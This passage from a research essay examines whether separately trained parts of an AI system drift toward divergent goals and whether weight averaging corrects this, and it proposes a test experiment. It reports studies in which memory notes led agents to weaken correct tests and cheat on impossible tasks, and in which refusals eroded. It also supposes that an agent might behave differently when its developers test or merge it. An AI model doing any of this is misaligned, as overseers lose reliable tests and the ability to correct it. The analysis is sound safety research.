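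A part trained this way might oppose averaging even if all the parts otherwise had the same goals. That would be a goal divergence, because the part and the rest of the system would want different weights to keep running, but it could be limited to this question. Disapproving of a replacement is also a much weaker response than acting to prevent it.

### Different weights and different behaviour

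There is very strong evidence that separate learning moves weights apart. Replicas separate even when their data are identically distributed, because they train on different random batches. Most models deployed today don't learn from use, and regular synchronization can keep the distance from growing, but some separation is almost certain in a system whose parts keep learning. This separation is only weak evidence of goal drift, since replicas can move far apart without harm.

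Separate training can also change behaviour. In Alssum and colleagues' experiments, a model lost far more of its refusals after training on arithmetic than after training on film reviews. The main objection to treating parameter drift as evidence of goal drift is that weights are a poor guide to behaviour. Earlier studies had treated abrupt changes in adapter weights as a sign of emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models toward misalignment and back, and found that these changes didn't consistently coincide with misaligned behaviour. Their finding is a good reason to test behaviour directly, but it doesn't cast doubt on the differences in behaviour that have been measured.

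### Drift without any change in weights

Parts can also start to behave differently while their weights stay identical. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, questioned models before and after they debated, read or did research. They also gave the models tasks in which each possible action implied a position, such as choosing a vegan restaurant. The table gives the percentage of answers and actions that changed. Debate and persuasion were about moral dilemmas and safety questions, while reading and research were about politics.

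| Activity | GPT-5, stated beliefs | GPT-5, actions | Claude 4 Sonnet, stated beliefs | Claude 4 Sonnet, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

Doing research changed few of GPT-5's stated beliefs but almost a tenth of its actions, so asking a model about its views may not reveal a change in how it acts. Under persuasion, stated beliefs changed within the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A changed answer isn't necessarily a fault, since a good argument should sometimes change a model's mind. Clark writes in *Import AI 434* that beliefs should be flexible, but that it is hard to say how flexible.

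Stored notes can change an agent's behavior more than a single conversation can. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen3 model saved strategies from its earlier work. With these in its context, its refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues found that notes from legitimate work can have a similar effect. Agents took notes while repairing outdated software tests, then used them to weaken correct tests that had caught broken safeguards. The notes also increased cheating on a set of impossible programming tasks, especially in stronger Claude Sonnet and Opus models.

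Liang and colleagues attribute such failures to agents writing lessons too generally or applying them too broadly. An agent that weakens a test for this reason has a bad habit or a false belief about what the task requires, and does not necessarily want the safeguard to fail. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) separates memory from character more directly, by swapping memories between an authoritarian agent and ordinary ones. Accumulated experience alone changed an agent's measured behaviour.

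Work records can also pass drift from one agent to another. All the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested kept to their profit goal for 30 steps despite messages urging them to consider emissions, but GPT-4o-mini drifted. When the newer models continued GPT-4o-mini's run after it had drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In another test, the instructions changed to the opposite goal halfway through, and Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept following the old one. A system that shares work records instead of merging weights could therefore spread one agent's bad conduct to the others.

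The amount of drift depends heavily on the model and its instructions. When Arike and colleagues simply told 2024 models to maximize profit, their drift scores under pressure were between 0.51 and 0.93, where 1 is complete drift. More emphatic instructions reduced drift in every model, and with these instructions Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for over 100,000 tokens. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, projects that drift would lower agents' task success from 87.3% to 50.6%, but this projection comes from a simulation.

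Weight drift is thus unnecessary for parts to behave differently. Averaging the weights can't remove such differences, but deleting or correcting the notes might.

### From behaviour to goals

The best evidence that training can change what a model pursues is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad answers leads to malicious behaviour elsewhere. Training on good answers can also cause misalignment. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes fine-tuning on examples that were appropriate in their own setting, then testing in a setting where the same behaviour was wrong. Misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on gender equality, and from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy. Parts with different jobs could therefore become misaligned in different ways.

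Other studies have found values much more stable. In *Value Drifts* (2025), supervised fine-tuning set a model's stances on topics such as abortion, and three common methods of preference training then hardly changed them. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) simulated conversations between agents with assigned values and found that between 1.9% (GPT-4o) and 6.4% (Gemma-4-E4B) of agents drifted from their early positions. Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. When they controlled for answer length, the rapid recovery that others had reported largely disappeared.

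These results don't rule out goal drift. *Value Drifts* used popular preference datasets, which are unlike a long job that rewards one part for beating another. An opinion on abortion is also different from an outcome a model works toward. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* reports that the simulated population's overall values were distorted, even though few individuals drifted.

But the parts' goals can also change without diverging, because all the parts might change in the same way, as Nadaf's models did after training on different kinds of bad advice. The evidence therefore makes goal divergence plausible when parts train on conflicting rewards, but gives little reason to expect it from ordinary specialization.

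### Whether synchronization would remove the difference

In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) merged a model trained on bad medical advice with one trained on risky financial advice. Both had become broadly misaligned, and the merged models kept 83–96% of this misalignment, whatever the mixing proportions. Because the two models shared this fault before merging, the result is evidence about shared faults, not about conflict between models.

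When only one model was misaligned, merging it with a harmless one reduced broad misalignment much more. The table shows the share that remained.

| Weight of the harmless model | Qwen2.5, 14B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 77% |
| 20% | 62% | 45% |
| 30% | 37% | 19% |
| 40% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 1% | 1% |

When eight parts are averaged equally, seven of them together have 87.5% of the weight, so a disposition that only the eighth has may be the easiest kind to remove. However, Zhou and Rodolà merged only low-rank adapters, and in these tests they scaled the harmless adapter to match the size of the harmful one. A part that had changed much more than the others could still dominate the average.

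The narrow behaviour also persisted more than the broad one. With 40% of the weight on the harmless model, the Qwen model kept 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice but only 10% of its broad misalignment. Such a model might pass a general test of values and still give dangerous answers in one field.

A stronger reason to doubt synchronization is that the parts go back to their separate jobs after each average. If two parts are rewarded for conflicting outcomes, the average is a temporary compromise, and local training pulls them apart again. Averaging also works best when the parts conflict least. In *VC-Soup* (2026), models trained on more consistent values merged with less loss of helpfulness and harmlessness. Frequent synchronization would still limit how far the parts could move between averages, so the last premise is most plausible when rewards conflict and synchronization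 is infrequent.

### Where the comparison with clients fails

A federated client minimizes a loss that its designers chose, and the theory of client drift predicts where its weights will move as a result. An agent's goals also depend on how its training generalizes. A part rewarded for every customer complaint it closes might learn to solve customers' problems, to please customers, or just to close complaints. All three goals could earn the same reward in training but lead to different behavior later. Two parts could therefore acquire different goals from the same loss, or the same goal from different losses. Shkolnikov's controllers learned a backward push when a sensor-based strategy would have worked better, even though pushing was not part of the rule that selected them.

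Clients also can't notice or oppose correction. When a server sends out new weights, each client continues training from them. A capable agent might know when its developers test or merge it, behave differently at those times, or keep records that favour its present goals. No convergence theorem for Federated Averaging covers such a client. But an agent can interfere with merging only if it has some influence over the process, and designers can try to withhold that influence.

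Accuracy can usually be checked against a reference answer. If averaging makes a model classify a ship as a frog, for example, the image's label shows the mistake. Values may have no such reference. Chen and colleagues point out that continual training on facts usually aims to preserve old knowledge, whereas old values are commitments that developers may want to keep, change or apply only in some contexts. According to *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026), combining people's conflicting preferences into one model is suboptimal in theory. *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) adds that a single evaluator shared by all clients may be wrong for every one of them. The joint optimum therefore can't serve as a neutral standard for values as it does for digit recognition.

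### How much accuracy reveals about goals

Evidence favours a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that the parts' goals have diverged, and $E$ an observation. Then

$$\frac{P(G\mid E)}{P(\text{not }G\mid E)}=\frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not }G)}\times\frac{P(E\mid G)}{P(E\mid\text{not }G)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the observation should change nobody's mind.

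A drop in accuracy after averaging is weak evidence that models' goals have diverged, because accuracy would probably drop either way. Averaging often lowers accuracy on skewed data even when models have no goals, as with Zhao and colleagues' image classifiers, which did much worse on such data. *MergeVLA* (2025) gives an example from robotics, with four models trained on different sets of handling tasks. Merging up to eight of the 32 blocks in their language component left a success rate of about 80%, but merging more than 21 made the robot fail completely.

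Copies of one original model can also often be averaged successfully. Nadaf cites image classifiers that kept 98.9% of their specialist performance when merged in pairs and 91.2% when merged in groups of eight. Models with incompatible goals could have equally compatible skills. For example, two models negotiating for opposite sides both need to understand contracts, and averaging them might fully preserve that understanding.

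The table starts from a 10% probability that goals have diverged. The probabilities in the second and third columns are invented to show the calculation.

| Observation | Probability if goals diverged | Probability if they didn't | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging lowers accuracy on skewed data | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 10.5% |
| Averaging preserves accuracy on similar data | 85% | 90% | 0.94 | 9.5% |
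| Parts with the same information choose conflicting outcomes | 60% | 5% | 12 | 57% |
| Parts with the same information choose the same outcomes | 40% | 95% | 0.42 | 4.5% |

Ten independent studies of accuracy would raise the probability only from 10% to 16%. Real studies would raise it less because they share datasets and methods.

A surprising result can be more informative. With the numbers in the first row, if accuracy on skewed data did not fall, the likelihood ratio would be 0.5 and the probability would drop to 5.3%. But these figures depend entirely on the small gap between two guesses. If accuracy were 90% likely to fall in both cases, neither result would provide any evidence.

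### A more direct experiment

The closest published experiment appears to be in *Vision Paper* (Jiang, Liu and Sarkar, 2026). Five clients received different mixtures of two preference datasets, one of conversations with an assistant and one of Reddit answers ranked by votes. The clients trained for 50 rounds of eight local steps, using a method that makes the preferred answer more likely relative to a reference model. Centralized training reached a loss of about 0.42. Federated Averaging stayed at 0.68 to 0.70 with its original reference model and reached about 0.62 when the server replaced the reference with the current averaged model every four rounds.

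Jiang and colleagues attribute the poor result to clients' reference models drifting apart, and give an example in which the gradients of two clients with opposite preferences cancel. But those gradients would also cancel if both clients used the same reference. The losses are also hard to compare, because the loss returns to $\ln 2\approx0.69$ whenever the current model becomes the reference, whatever the model has learned.

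The experiment is also weak evidence about trained values. The model had only 16 million parameters and started from random weights, so it had no earlier values to lose. Jiang and colleagues used 120 preference pairs and one synchronization interval, and measured success on the same kinds of preferences.

*FIRM* (2025) describes a related test in which half the clients used a different reward model from the rest. The balance between the training objectives developed almost identically. But both reward models scored helpfulness, so the clients had similar aims from the start.

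A decisive experiment would start with four copies of one language model that already refuses harmful requests and answers honestly. Each copy would train for 20,000 steps under one of three conditions:

- All copies do the same job, on random portions of the same data.
- The copies do different but compatible jobs, such as medicine, programming, law and arithmetic.
- The copies do conflicting jobs, such as negotiating for buyers and sellers, and each receives rewards only for its own results.

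In each condition, researchers would average the weights every 100, 1,000 or 5,000 steps, or only once at the end. Copies that synchronize influence each other, so researchers would have to repeat each run with the whole system rather than a single copy. Three runs of each of the twelve combinations would require 144 copies.

The researchers would test values before training, just before and just after selected merges, and again after the next stretch of local training to see whether a difference returns. Besides refusals, the tests should cover honesty when a lie would earn a higher reward, and choices between outcomes when every copy has the same information and can carry out either option. All copies should receive the same neutral instructions, so that the instructions can't cause a difference.

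The analysis has to separate a change that all copies share from a difference between them. For a given condition and interval, let $\bar y_j$ be the average score on job $j$ over $R$ runs, and $s^2$ the variance between runs on the same job after subtracting each run's overall average. An estimate of the variance due to the jobs is

$$D^2=\mathrm{Var}_j(\bar y_j)-\frac{s^2}{R}$$

Suppose the original model refused 90% of harmful requests, and after training the averages for the four jobs are 40%, 50%, 50% and 60%. If $s$ is 10 points and there are three runs per job, $D$ is about 6 points. The copies would have lost 40 points on average but diverged only slightly because of their different jobs.

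Several controls would help identify the cause. A model trained centrally on all the jobs would show how much of the change comes from the data instead of from separate training. Other copies should do the jobs with frozen weights and accumulate only notes. *Layered Mutability* (2026) offers a useful design for these copies. It restores an agent's original self-description but keeps the memories the agent formed under a different one. *SEABench* (2026) likewise tries to establish whether an agent's accumulated experience caused an unsafe action or the agent would have taken it anyway. The original model should take every test too. *MicroVerse* (2026) warns that a kind remark from an agent with a ruthless persona may reflect the underlying model's usual tendencies instead of anything the agent learned.

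If the copies' choices differed no more between jobs than between repeated runs of the same job, their behaviour would not be evidence that these jobs had given them different goals. If the differences disappeared after merging and stayed small after further training, synchronization would be enough to control them. The argument would gain most support if copies with different but compatible jobs came to pursue conflicting outcomes and did so again after each merge. If this happened only when the rewards conflicted, the rewards would be the likely cause.
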